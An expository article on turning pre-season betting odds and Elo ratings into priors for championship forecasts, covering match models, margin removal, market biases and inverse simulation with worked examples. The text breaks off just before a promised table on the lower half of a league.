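# Pre-season betting odds and Elo ratings as priors for forecasting sports championships

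## What a match model needs before the first match

A championship forecast gives each team's probability of finishing first and, usually, of finishing in every other place. Before each season, bookmakers publish something close to such a forecast in their odds on each team becoming champion (the title odds). Statisticians build their forecasts from match results, but there are none at the start of a season, so their models need a starting belief about how good each team is, called a prior. Two obvious sources for a prior are the title odds and rating systems such as Elo, which raises or lowers a team's rating after each match according to how far the result differed from what was expected.

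Most statistical forecasts of a league combine a match model, which uses the strengths of two teams to estimate the chances of each result, with a season simulation, which turns those chances into a league table. Nguyen and Tran (2026) describe the usual simulation procedure in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*. The simulation starts from the current table, the team strengths and the remaining fixtures. It draws a random result for each fixture using the match model's probabilities, and awards three points for a win and one for a draw, to produce one possible final table. This is repeated thousands of times, and a team's title probability is the share of tables in which it finishes first. The same tables give the chances of a top-four place or relegation. Over three Premier League seasons, Nguyen and Tran's simulated tables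 differed from the real ones by an average of 5.5 points and 2.1 places per team.

The sports data company Opta ran such a simulation before the 2025–26 Premier League season, playing out every match 10,000 times, according to the BBC's *Who does Opta's Supercomputer put in the relegation battle?* Liverpool were the predicted champions. The sports site Stadium Astro reported that Arsenal won the league in 24.3% of the runs, Manchester City in 18.8% and Manchester United in 0.6%. No matches had been played, so these percentages depended on the team strengths that Opta put in. Stats Perform, which owns Opta, lists betting-market signals among the inputs to its predictions.

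### Three match models

Match models return probabilities because no amount of information determines a result in advance. Király and Qian (2017) write in *Modelling Competitive Sports* that a good prediction will come closer to the correct odds, though it will not identify the exact result.

The simplest model in wide use is the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each team *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> on a log scale, and the chance that team *i* beats team *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

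$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The model gives equal teams a 50% chance each. A team whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and a team whose strength is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The only input is a list of who played whom and who won. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) fits the model to the matches that five leading tennis players contested between 2014 and 2018. Roger Federer's estimated strength is 1.136 and Rafael Nadal's is −0.062, which gives Federer a 76.8% chance of beating Nadal. Since only differences in strength matter, adding ten to every player's strength would not change the probabilities, and analysts usually fix the scale by making the strengths sum to zero. Elo's formula for the expected result is the same curve on a different scale.

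To model home advantage, the analyst adds a constant to the home team's strength. Draws are harder to model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes an extension with an extra parameter for draws, and also the cruder practice of counting a draw as half a win and half a defeat. The cruder method works well enough for estimating strengths but gives no probability of a draw.

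A goals model gets round the problem by predicting the score. In the version that Maher proposed in 1982, which *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) sets out, each team has one number for attack and one for defence. These fix the number of goals λ that each side can expect:

$$\log\lambda_{\text{home}}=\mu+h+\text{att}_{\text{home}}+\text{def}_{\text{away}},\qquad \log\lambda_{\text{away}}=\mu+\text{att}_{\text{away}}+\text{def}_{\text{home}}$$

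Here μ sets the general level of scoring, *h* is home advantage, and a low "def" means a good defence. Each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, in which the probability of exactly *k* goals is λ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/k!. Multiplying the two teams' probabilities gives the probability of each score, and adding these up for every score in which the home side leads gives the probability of a home win. If the home team is expected to score 1.5 goals and the visitors 1.1, the probabilities are 46% for a home win, 26% for a draw and 28% for an away win.

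The model uses the goals of both sides, so it gets two observations from each match where Bradley–Terry gets one, as *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) points out. It assumes that the two sides score independently, which makes 0–0 and 1–1 too rare. In 1997, Dixon and Coles published a correction that adjusts the probabilities of the four lowest scores. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, estimated the size of this correction from club football. Their value raises the probability of a draw in the example from about 26% to 27%. For national teams, many of which have rarely played each other, *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) drops the separate attack and defence numbers and bases both goal rates mainly on the difference in Elo ratings.

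Ordered models skip the goals and treat defeat, draw and victory as three stretches of a single line. The match has a balance *z*, equal to the home team's strength minus the visitors' plus home advantage, and two thresholds θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> mark off the draw from the wins on either side:

$$P(\text{away win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-z)}},\qquad P(\text{away win or draw})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2-z)}}$$

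The difference between the two probabilities is the chance of a draw, and the remainder is the chance of a home win. With thresholds at −0.55 and 0.55 and a balance of 0.4, this model, the ordered logit, again gives 46% for a home win, 26% for a draw and 28% for an away win. The ordered probit, which *A simple Bayesian procedure for forecasting* (2015) applies to the Champions League, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Both models can take any summary of team strength as input. For example, *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (2026) uses Elo ratings, squad valuations from the website Transfermarkt, or both as inputs to an ordered probit.

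The choice among these models probably matters less than newcomers expect. Shelopugin and Sirotkin compared a rating model that predicts results directly with several goals models, using more than 300,000 club matches from seasons starting in 2021 or later. The models were equally accurate overall, but the rating model was substantially better in international club matches. By examining its components, they traced this advantage to its starting ratings, which depended on each club's league. Teams in these matches have few opponents in common, so results give little information about their relative strength, much as in the first weeks of a season.

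### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In a simplified example, a team's strength can only be −1, 0 or +1, all its opponents are average (strength 0) and there are no draws. The team wins its first three matches and loses the fourth. The likelihood of a given strength is the probability that a team of that strength would produce those results. For +1 it is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.105.

The forecaster needs a prior as well as the likelihood to work out how probable each strength is. The prior is the probability of each strength before the matches. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling the three products to add up to 100%, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each strength after the results are known. The table shows this calculation for a team the forecaster knows nothing special about and for a team that began the season as title favourite.

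| Strength | Chance of beating an average team | Likelihood | Ordinary team: prior | Ordinary team: posterior | Favourite: prior | Favourite: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.014 | 25% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.063 | 50% | 51% | 25% | 17% |
| +1 | 73% | 0.105 | 25% | 43% | 70% | 82% |

After identical results, the ordinary team now has a 59% chance of winning its fifth match and the favourite has a 69% chance. A forecaster who used only their records would give both teams a 75% chance.

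Real models let strength take any value and usually give each team a bell-shaped prior centred on the best guess, with a width that reflects the uncertainty in that guess. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. The season simulation should also account for this uncertainty by drawing a new set of strengths from the posterior before each run. Reusing the single best estimate in every run tends to make the leading team's title probability too high.

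### Week two without a prior

Suppose a team has won both of its first two matches and the model has no prior. The usual method is then maximum likelihood, which picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Whelan (2017) notes in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* that this gives the same answer as the peak of the posterior under a flat prior, which treats every log-strength, however large, as equally plausible.

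Against average opponents, a team of strength 2 wins two matches out of two with probability 0.78, a team of strength 5 with probability 0.987, and a team of strength 10 with probability 0.9999. The probability keeps rising with strength, so the maximum likelihood estimate of an unbeaten team's strength is infinite. Butler and Whelan point out that maximum likelihood makes each team's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and a team can expect two wins from two matches only if it is certain to win both. More matches don't always help. In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) gives the example of a player who has beaten another five times in a row and whose estimated chance of a sixth win is exactly 100%.

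In the season simulation, the team wins every remaining match in all 10,000 runs, unless it meets another team with an infinite estimate, in which case the model can't produce a win probability. A goals model has a similar problem. If a team has yet to concede, the model predicts that its opponents will score no goals against it for the rest of the season.

The failure is also common. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist only if, however the teams are split into two groups, each group has won at least one match against the other. A single team that has won or lost all its matches violates this condition. After two rounds of a sport without draws, the condition can hold only if every team has won once and lost once.

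Almost any sensible prior fixes this. One of the mildest, in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), is equivalent to giving each team one fictitious win and one fictitious defeat. A team with two wins from two then has three from four, and if its opponents were average, its chance in the next match is 75%. For the 2025 Major League Baseball season, Glickman chose the number of fictitious games that best predicted games held back from the fitting. This was 40 wins and 40 defeats for every team, against a real schedule of 162 games. With that prior, two wins from two would leave a team at 42 from 82, or 51%. Baseball results are very noisy, so the number should not be carried over to football, but Glickman needed this strong a prior even with a full season of data.

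Fictitious games of this kind pull every team's estimated strength towards the same central value. This suits an official ranking, where, as Whelan observes, prior information that distinguishes between teams would be considered unfair. A forecaster can use such information, and it would make no sense to start last year's champions level with a newly promoted side if the champions have kept their squad.

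A forecaster can get a better starting belief from three main sources. The first is betting markets, which offer odds on the champion and on final positions. Baumer and colleagues rate betting data as probably the best source for a team's true chance of winning a game, though title odds still have to be converted into team strengths. The second is ratings and rankings, such as Elo, which carry over what teams did in earlier seasons. The third is the early matches of the season itself. In this case the forecaster ignores everything before opening day, starts all teams equal, and uses the early matches to form the prior for the later ones.

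### Scoring a forecast

Comparing these sources requires scoring their forecasts. A twenty-team league season has 380 matches but only one champion, so most of the evidence comes from match forecasts. Three scores are common, and lower is better for all of them.

If the home team wins after the earlier forecast of 46% home win, 26% draw and 28% away win, the log loss is −ln 0.46 = 0.777, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others, so it is 0.54² + 0.26² + 0.28² = 0.438. The ranked probability score (RPS) puts the outcomes in order, from home win to draw to away win, and compares the forecast's running totals with those of the actual result. The forecast gives 0.46 to a home win and 0.72 to a home win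 or draw, while the actual result gives 1 to both, so the RPS is half of 0.54² + 0.28², or 0.185.

| Result | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.777 | 0.438 | 0.185 |
| Draw | 1.347 | 0.838 | 0.145 |
| Away win | 1.273 | 0.798 | 0.365 |

For comparison, a forecast of one third for each result always has a log loss of 1.099 and a Brier score of 0.667.

In the draw row, the forecast gets its worst log loss and Brier score but its best RPS, even though it rated a draw the least likely result. RPS takes account of distance, and a draw lies next to both kinds of win, so little of the probability was far from it. Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that football forecasts need a score with this property, and RPS became the field's preferred score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disagrees. All three scores are proper,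 meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities, so the important difference is how quickly each score identifies the better forecaster. In Wheatcroft's two simulation experiments, log loss identified the perfect forecasts sooner than the other two did. That is a good reason to prefer log loss where a study reports it, although much of the football literature reports only RPS.

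Log loss also penalizes confident errors most heavily of the three. If a model gives a team a 100% chance of winning and the team doesn't win, the log loss for that match is infinite, and so is the model's average, however good its other forecasts are. A model without a prior is likely to make such an error within the first few weeks.

Scores from different studies are often not comparable because definitions vary. Wheatcroft, for example, uses base-2 logarithms, which make every log score about 1.44 times as large as natural logarithms would. The safe comparison is between two forecasts of the same matches, scored with the same formula.

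## From quoted odds to probabilities

A forecaster has to convert title odds into probabilities before using them as a prior. Decimal odds give the total return on a winning £1 bet, including the stake. At odds of 4.0, a winning £10 bet returns £40, of which £30 is profit. Those odds would be fair for a team with a 25% chance of winning the title, so the inverse of the odds, 1/4.0, is a first estimate of the probability.

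The estimate is usually too high. Suppose four teams play a knockout, and a bookmaker offers these odds on the winner:

| Team | Decimal odds | Inverse odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.786 | 0.56 |
| B | 4.762 | 0.21 |
| C | 4.762 | 0.21 |
| D | 14.286 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 1.05 |

Exactly one team will win, so the true probabilities sum to 1. The 5% excess is the bookmaker's margin, which is slightly larger than the bookmaker's share of the stakes. Someone who staked £56 on A, £21 each on B and C, and £7 on D would pay £105 and get back £100 whoever won, a loss of 4.8%. Many online calculators confuse the two figures, as the economist Karl Whelan points out in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*. The gap grows with the margin. If the inverse odds sum to 1.5, the margin is 50%, but the bookmaker keeps 33% of the stakes.

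Position markets work the same way, except that the true probabilities sum to the number of places. In a top-four market they sum to 4, so any excess over 4 in the probabilities implied by the odds is margin.

### Why title markets carry larger margins

Bookmakers' margins are larger on title odds than on single matches. The average margin on Premier League matches at six large bookmakers fell from 9% in 2005/06 to 4% in 2017/18, according to the reference article *Mathematics of bookmaking*. *Predictive Bookmaker Consensus Model for the UEFA Euro 2016* (Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik, 2016) reports a median margin of 15.1% across 19 bookmakers' odds on the tournament winner, using a slightly different definition explained below. The inverse odds listed in the paper sum to 1.11 at Bet365 and 1.14 at bwin.

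One reason is that most teams in a title market are outsiders, and small errors on outsiders cost a bookmaker a lot. If a team priced at 1% really has a 2% chance, the bookmaker pays out twice as much as planned. The same one-point error on a team priced at 50% raises the payout by only 2%. According to the sports statistics blog Matter of Stats, a bookmaker that wants equal protection against errors of equal size must put nine times the proportional margin on a 10% outsider as on the 90% favourite in a two-team match.

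The market for league winners also runs for almost a full year, as Hvattum (2013) notes in *Analyzing Information Efficiency in the Betting Market for Association Football League Winners*, and this makes the overpricing of outsiders hard to correct. Suppose a team with a 0.5% chance trades at 1% on an exchange where, unlike at an ordinary bookmaker, customers can bet against teams. Betting against it means putting up 99 to receive 100 if the team fails, for an expected gain of about 0.5% over nine months, which is usually less than a savings account would pay.

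Few people bet on outsiders, so the odds on them get little scrutiny. In the Euro 2016 data, 10Bet and ComeOn quoted identical odds on 22 of the 24 teams, but 10Bet offered 501 on Albania and ComeOn offered 101.

Prices on prediction markets, where customers trade with each other, also sum to more than 100%. On 20 August 2026, the day before the Premier League season began, Sports Illustrated's *Arsenal Big Prediction Market Favorites to Win Premier League* (2026) listed the prices of seven clubs on the US exchange Kalshi. They were 45% for Arsenal, 21% for Manchester City, 13% for Liverpool, 12% for Chelsea, 9% for Manchester United, 4% for Tottenham and 2% for Aston Villa. These sum to 106%, even without the other thirteen clubs. Rounding could explain up to 3.5 points of this. The displayed price can also differ from what a buyer pays. A 10-dollar trade on Arsenal would have made a profit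 of 11.37 dollars, which implies a price of about 47%. The excess was probably smaller than the Euro 2016 bookmakers' margins, but a forecaster would still have to remove it.

### Four ways to remove the margin

Each method starts from the inverse odds *q<sub>i</sub>* = 1/*o<sub>i</sub>*, where *o<sub>i</sub>* are the quoted odds on team *i*. The methods differ in the assumption about how the bookmaker spreads the margin over the teams.

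**Proportional scaling** divides each inverse by their sum *S*:

$$p_i=\frac{q_i}{S}$$

In *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, Karl Whelan explains that this gives the bookmaker's own probabilities exactly if the bookmaker applied the same margin to every outcome. In the four-team knockout, a bet on any team would then lose 4.8% of the stake on average.

**The Innsbruck adjustment**, which Zeileis and colleagues use, assumes that the bookmaker takes a fixed share of the winnings and leaves the returned stake alone. The fair winnings on a stake of 1 are (1 − *p*)/*p*, which are the "true odds" in their formula: quoted odds = true odds × δ + 1. Here δ is the payout rate and the 1 is the returned stake. Solving for the probability gives

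$$p_i=\frac{\delta}{\delta+o_i-1}$$

with δ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The median of 15.1% for Euro 2016 is 1 − δ. In the four-team example δ is 0.924, so the bookmaker keeps 7.6% of fair winnings. The average loss on a bet is (1 − δ)(1 − *p*), or 3.5% of the stake on A and 7.1% on D. It can't exceed 7.6% for any team, however remote its chances. Among outsiders, therefore, the Innsbruck adjustment behaves almost exactly like proportional scaling.

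**The power method** raises every inverse to the same power:

$$p_i=q_i^{\,k}$$

The exponent *k* is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1, here about 1.044. The method assumes that the proportional margin keeps growing as the odds get longer. The average loss is 2.5% on A and 11.1% on D.

**Shin's method** comes from an economic model in which a share *z* of the money comes from insiders who already know the winner. An insider gains most when the winner was at long odds, so the bookmaker shortens long odds the most. Reversing the model gives

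$$p_i=\frac{\sqrt{z^2+4(1-z)\,q_i^2/S}-z}{2(1-z)}$$

where *z* is again set to make the probabilities sum to 1. In the example *z* is 1.7%, and the average loss is 3.1% on A and 13.1% on D.

The table compares the four methods on the knockout and on two teams from bwin's Euro 2016 odds, France (4.33) and Albania (501).

| Method | A | B and C (each) | D | France | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
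| Proportional | 53.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 20.2% | 0.17% |
| Innsbruck | 54.1% | 19.7% | 6.5% | 20.4% | 0.17% |
| Power | 54.6% | 19.6% | 6.2% | 21.2% | 0.14% |
| Shin | 54.3% | 19.8% | 6.1% | 21.3% | 0.05% |

The choice of method changes France's probability by about one percentage point, but Albania's probability is more than three times as high under proportional scaling as under Shin's method. Albania's difference hardly affects a forecast of who will win, but team strengths are on a log scale, where a threefold difference is large. Strengths derived from title odds are therefore much less certain for the weakest teams than for the contenders.

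### The favourite–longshot bias

Studies of betting markets have generally found that bets on outsiders lose more than bets on favourites, so proportional scaling is generally not enough. The psychologist Richard Griffith documented this favourite–longshot bias at American racetracks in 1949. Karl Whelan's *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (2023) sorted the players in 56,004 professional tennis matches between 2011 and June 2022 into twenty groups by their probability of winning under proportional scaling. The loss rate on bets rose as that probability fell, and it was especially high for the most extreme outsiders.

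The older explanations are that bettors may overrate small chances or enjoy long odds for their own sake. These explanations work well for racetrack pools, where the bets determine the odds. Whelan argues that they fail for competing bookmakers, because a rival could offer slightly better odds on the overpriced outsider and attract those bettors.

His own explanation starts with the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance, and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. With fair odds, half of them would back each side. With a 5% charge on both sides, only those who put the favourite's chance above 84.2% would back it, and those who put it below 78.9% would back the outsider. So 29% of potential bettors would back the favourite and 44% the outsider. The bookmaker would then hold more bets on the outsider, where its profits are also more volatile.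 If it dislikes risk, it will shorten the outsider's odds and lengthen the favourite's.

Whelan's model has only two contestants, so it doesn't directly predict the size of the bias in a title market. But the volatility problem is much worse for a team at odds of 500 than for a tennis player at 10, and the long wait for payment makes the bias harder to correct. It seems reasonable to expect the bias to be at least as strong in title odds as in match odds.

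Whelan is also sceptical of the model behind Shin's method. It has a bookmaker with no competitors and some bettors who know the result in advance, which is hard to believe of a major football league that the media cover in detail. But a formula can fit well even if its assumptions are wrong, so the methods have to be compared on how well they perform.

### Which method forecasts best

*On determining probability forecasts from betting odds* (Štrumbelj, 2014) found Shin's method more accurate than proportional scaling. *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds* (Štrumbelj, 2016) confirmed that proportional scaling gives biased probabilities. The differences between methods were large enough to reverse conclusions about how uncertain matches were. Clarke, Kovalchik and Ingram (2017) tested the power method on large datasets from three sports. It beat proportional scaling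 in all of them and did at least as well as Shin's method.

The largest comparison is *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026), which converted five bookmakers' odds on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons into probabilities and scored them by log loss. The paper also proposed a method that subtracts the same number of standard errors from the inverse of each outcome's odds. This method appears in the table as "equal confidence" because it makes the bookmaker equally confident of a profit on each outcome.

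| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Power | Equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

Proportional scaling performs worst at all five bookmakers, and the power method does slightly better than Shin's at each. The odds improve on a forecast that gives every result a one-third chance by about 0.095, and switching from proportional scaling to the power method adds only 0.0002 to 0.0012.

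Goto and colleagues prefer their own method, which had the lowest log loss at three bookmakers, but it doesn't suit title odds. It subtracts nearly the same number of percentage points from every team's implied probability. In the four-team knockout this gives a plausible 55.0, 19.7, 19.7 and 5.6%. With bwin's Euro 2016 odds, it would subtract about 0.6 percentage points from each team, giving Hungary, Northern Ireland and Albania negative probabilities. Goto and colleagues use proportional scaling instead when this happens. It happened less than 0.1% of the time in their match data, but it would happen routinely in a title market.

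They also measured the favourite–longshot bias by raising the inverse odds to a power, rescaling them to sum to 1, and choosing the power that best fitted past results. Without any bias the best power would be 1, but it was 1.06 for Pinnacle, 1.08 for Bet365, 1.12 for Bet&Win and William Hill, and 1.15 for Interwetten. Their data supported Shin's assumptions less well. In his model, a smaller margin indicates fewer insiders, so low-margin odds should contain less information and forecast worse. They found no significant relationship between margin and accuracy.

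The bias-correcting methods predicted too few draws, apparently because draws usually have long odds but are less affected by the bias. This weakness does not matter here because a title market has no draws.

The power method is therefore a sensible default for title odds. It never produces a negative probability, and it beat proportional scaling at every bookmaker tested. But the evidence comes from matches with two or three possible results, few of which are as unlikely as a 500-to-1 champion. A forecaster who cares about the bottom half of the table should also run Shin's method and treat the gap between the two methods' estimates as part of the uncertainty.

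### Averaging several bookmakers

Using several bookmakers reduces the effect of one firm's mistakes. Zeileis and colleagues remove each bookmaker's margin separately and then average on the log-odds scale. If bookmaker *b* gives team *i* the probability *p<sub>ib</sub>*, the consensus of *m* bookmakers is

$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m}\ln\frac{p_{ib}}{1-p_{ib}},\qquad \bar p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_i}}$$

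The log-odds scale matters most for outsiders. If one bookmaker gives a team 0.5% and another gives it 2%, the ordinary average is 1.25%, while the log-odds average is 1.0%, which is twice the lower figure and half the higher one. An unusually short price on an outsider, such as ComeOn's 101 on Albania, therefore raises the consensus less than it would in an ordinary average.

For Euro 2016 the consensus was 21.5% for France, 20.1% for Germany and 13.7% for Spain. Probabilities averaged in this way no longer sum to exactly 100%. The published figures for the 24 teams add up to about 99.5%, which a final proportional rescaling corrects.

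The nineteen bookmakers' odds are not all independent. 10Bet and ComeOn published near-identical lists, and 32Red and Unibet quoted the same odds on each of the twelve leading teams. A simple average counts shared odds once for every firm that quotes them, and the agreement among these firms makes the consensus look firmer than it is. A forecaster can reduce the problem by keeping only one list from each group of near-copies.

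### Are season-long markets efficient?

Removing the margin gives the market's probabilities, which may still be wrong. Economists call a market weak-form efficient if nobody can profit from knowing past prices, and semi-strong efficient if nobody can profit from any public information. Hvattum tested the odds for football league winners for both forms of efficiency and found mixed results, with some signs that the market was inefficient in both senses.

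Data on past champions can't settle which margin method is right for the weakest teams, because each league has only one champion a year. Suppose the odds give each of 1,000 outsiders a 0.2% chance of winning the title, and the true chance is 0.1%. The odds then imply two champions among them on average, instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even a sample of that size would take more than 50 seasons of a twenty-team league to collect.

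American win totals are easier to test because every team produces a result every year. The bookmaker sets a line, such as 10.5 wins, and customers bet on whether the team will finish over or under it. Woodland and Woodland (2015), in *The National Football League season wins total betting market*, found this market highly inefficient, with opportunities for profit. Their *Testing Profitability in the NBA Season Wins Total Betting Market* found that prices were slightly more efficient but some strategies were still profitable. Bettors gave too much weight to a team's previous season and preferred strong teams. Woodland and Woodland (2016) reported similar errors in baseball in *Additional evidence of heuristic-based inefficiency in season wins total betting markets*.

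Simple counts from the NFL suggest the same. According to the sports site Yardbarker, only 85 of the 205 teams with a line of ten wins or more since 1990 have beaten it, and these teams fell short by an average of almost 0.6 wins per season. The error looks smaller in recent data. RotoWire's *2026 NFL Win Totals* found that over ten recent seasons, teams with lines of ten or more finished an average of 0.16 wins below them, while teams with lines between 6 and 7.5 finished an average of 0.16 wins above.

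The bias in win totals is close to the opposite of the favourite–longshot bias. Win totals are too high for the best teams, while title odds tend to imply too low a probability for them relative to the rest. The two findings are compatible because an over/under bet has no longshot side, as each side usually wins about half the time. If customers like to bet on good teams doing well, the bookmaker can set those teams' lines a little high. A forecaster who uses both markets should correct them separately, raising the favourites' implied title probabilities and lowering the strongest teams' win totals.

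The lines for win totals also include something like a margin. In a sample that numberFire's *NFL Betting* examined, the average line was 8.17 wins, although teams in a 16-game season without ties must average exactly 8. Subtracting 0.17 from every line is a crude but reasonable fix. The odds on each side matter too, since a bookmaker can offer better odds on the over instead of moving the line.

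The markets remain usable as a prior despite these biases. NFL win totals miss by 2.2 wins on average, according to the analysis site The 33rd Team, so a bias of 0.16 or even 0.6 wins is small by comparison. The profits from betting on these biases are also small. The site's best rule, betting the under on every line from 9 to 13, won 52.7% of the time from 2002 onwards, just above the 52.4% a bettor needs to break even at the usual odds of 1.91. The 33rd Team also picked this rule after seeing the results.

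Bettors also remove some errors soon after the prices appear. A writer for Football Perspective found several attractive bets among the first win totals for the 2013 NFL season and travelled to Las Vegas about a week after their release, but never got the chance to place them. A forecaster should therefore use the latest odds available before the first match, which also reflect the summer's transfers and injuries.

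## From title probabilities to team strengths

With the bookmaker's margin removed, title odds give each team's chance of finishing first, but a match model needs team strengths. In the consensus odds for Euro 2016, France was about a hundred times as likely as Albania to win the title, yet the strengths that Zeileis and colleagues derived from those odds give France only an 85% chance of beating Albania in a match. The champion had to get through seven matches, so a moderate advantage in each one compounded into a very large difference in title chances.

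Title odds also depend on the draw, so ranking teams by them can put teams in the wrong order. Turkey's title chance was 1.1% and Switzerland's 1.4%, but Turkey came out as the slightly stronger team. Turkey's group contained Spain, Croatia and the Czech Republic, while Switzerland's contained Romania and Albania, two of the weakest teams. Switzerland reached the last 16 in 67% of simulation runs and Turkey in 56%.

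### Inverse simulation

A season simulation turns strengths into title probabilities. Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2010), in *Forecasting sports tournaments by ratings of (prob)abilities*, ran the process backwards, searching for the strengths with which a simulated tournament reproduces the bookmakers' probabilities. Applied to Euro 2008, the method showed that weak groups had helped both finalists, Germany and Spain. Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024*, describe the loop in detail:

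1. **Guess** a strength for every team. The log-odds of its title probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), will do as a start.
2. **Simulate** the whole tournament 100,000 times with these strengths, and count how often each team wins.
3. **Compare** the simulated title probabilities with the market's. The measure is the root-mean-square gap between the simulated log-odds ℓ̃<sub>i</sub> and the market's log-odds ℓ<sub>i</sub> over all *N* teams:

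$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\tilde\ell_i-\ell_i)^2}$$

4. **Correct** the strengths. Lower every team that won too often and raise every team that won too rarely, by a small step that shrinks slightly from round to round.
5. **Repeat** from step 2 until the gap is below 0.05.

### The four-team knockout by hand

The four-team knockout from the previous section is small enough to solve without a computer. Proportional scaling of its odds gave A a 53.3% chance, B and C 20% each, and D 6.7%. Suppose the semi-finals are A against D and B against C. It is easiest here to write the Bradley–Terry model with ratios, so that a team's chance of winning a match is its own number divided by the sum of the two teams' numbers. (The log-scale strength θ is the logarithm of this number.) The numbers 4, 2, 2 and 1 reproduce the title probabilities exactly:

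- **A** beats D with probability 4/5, and then beats B or C with probability 4/6. The product is 8/15, or 53.3%.
- **B** beats C with probability 1/2. In the final it meets A with probability 4/5 and wins 1/3 of the time, or meets D with probability 1/5 and wins 2/3 of the time. Its title chance is 1/2 × (4/5 × 1/3 + 1/5 × 2/3) = 1/5, or 20%.
- **C** has the same strength and the same path as B, so it also has 20%.
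- **D** beats A with probability 1/5, and then beats B or C with probability 1/3. The product is 1/15, or 6.7%.

The loop finds these strengths within two corrections if each one removes half of a team's gap in log-odds:

| | A | B and C (each) | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 77.2% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.13 |
| After one correction | 51.8% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.06 |
| After two corrections | 52.9% | 20.3% | 6.6% | 0.02 |
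| Market | 53.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% | |

The first guess is much too spread out because it uses title log-odds as strengths, even though the champion has to win two matches. The error would be larger in a longer tournament.

Now keep the strengths and change the draw, so that A meets B and C meets D:

| Semi-finals | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D and B–C | 53.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
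| A–B and C–D | 47.4% | 18.5% | 25.9% | 8.1% |

B and C are equally good, but C is now far more likely to win the title. *The uncertainty of a tournament draw* (2025) measures the draw's effect as the standard deviation of a team's chance of success over the possible draws. With the three draws possible here, that standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points for A and 3.2 for B.

The forecaster knows the odds and has to work backwards to the strengths. If a bookmaker quoted the original probabilities (53.3, 20, 20 and 6.7%) after A had been drawn against B, the strengths would have to be about 5.5, 2.6, 1.9 and 1. B and C would have the same title odds, but B would beat C 58% of the time. The forecaster therefore has to use the real draw and rules, which can be a lot of work. In the 2026 World Cup, eight of the twelve third-placed teams went through, and Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets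 machine learning*, counts 495 possible ways of assigning them to matches in the next round. His group still used inverse simulation for that tournament, with odds from 24 bookmakers.

### Limits of the inversion

The recovered strengths are specific to the match model used to recover them. Early versions of the method used Bradley–Terry, which, as *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) notes, gives only a winner for each match. Groll and colleagues instead use a Poisson model of goals, in which two equal teams are expected to score 1.16 each. In their model, France's strength at Euro 2020 was 0.54 higher than Hungary's, which gives 1.99 expected goals for France and 0.68 for Hungary. In a Bradley–Terry model, the same difference would give France a 63% chance of winning, with no draws. A prior for a goals model should therefore come from an inversion that uses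 the same goals model.

A close match to the title odds is also not evidence that the strengths are right, because the model can fit almost any odds, including badly mistaken ones. With 20 teams, the model has 19 free strengths, since only the differences between teams matter. The title odds also contain 19 independent numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1.

Simulation noise is a smaller problem. A team with a 0.2% title chance wins about 200 of 100,000 simulated tournaments, but that count typically varies by about 14 in either direction. This is an error of 0.07 in log-odds, more than the gap at which the loop stops. Using the same random numbers in each pass of the loop keeps the noise from pushing the corrections back and forth.

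### The lower half of a league

Every team in a league plays every other team twice, so there is no knockout-style draw to account for. A 38-match season also leaves much less room for luck than a knockout, so weaker teams almost never win the title. An average team that wins 37.5% of its matches, loses 37.5% and draws the rest has a standard deviation of about 8 points from luck alone. The table uses this figure for every team. It also assumes that a team needs 85 points to win the league and 68 to finish in the top four, and is relegated with 36 or fewer.

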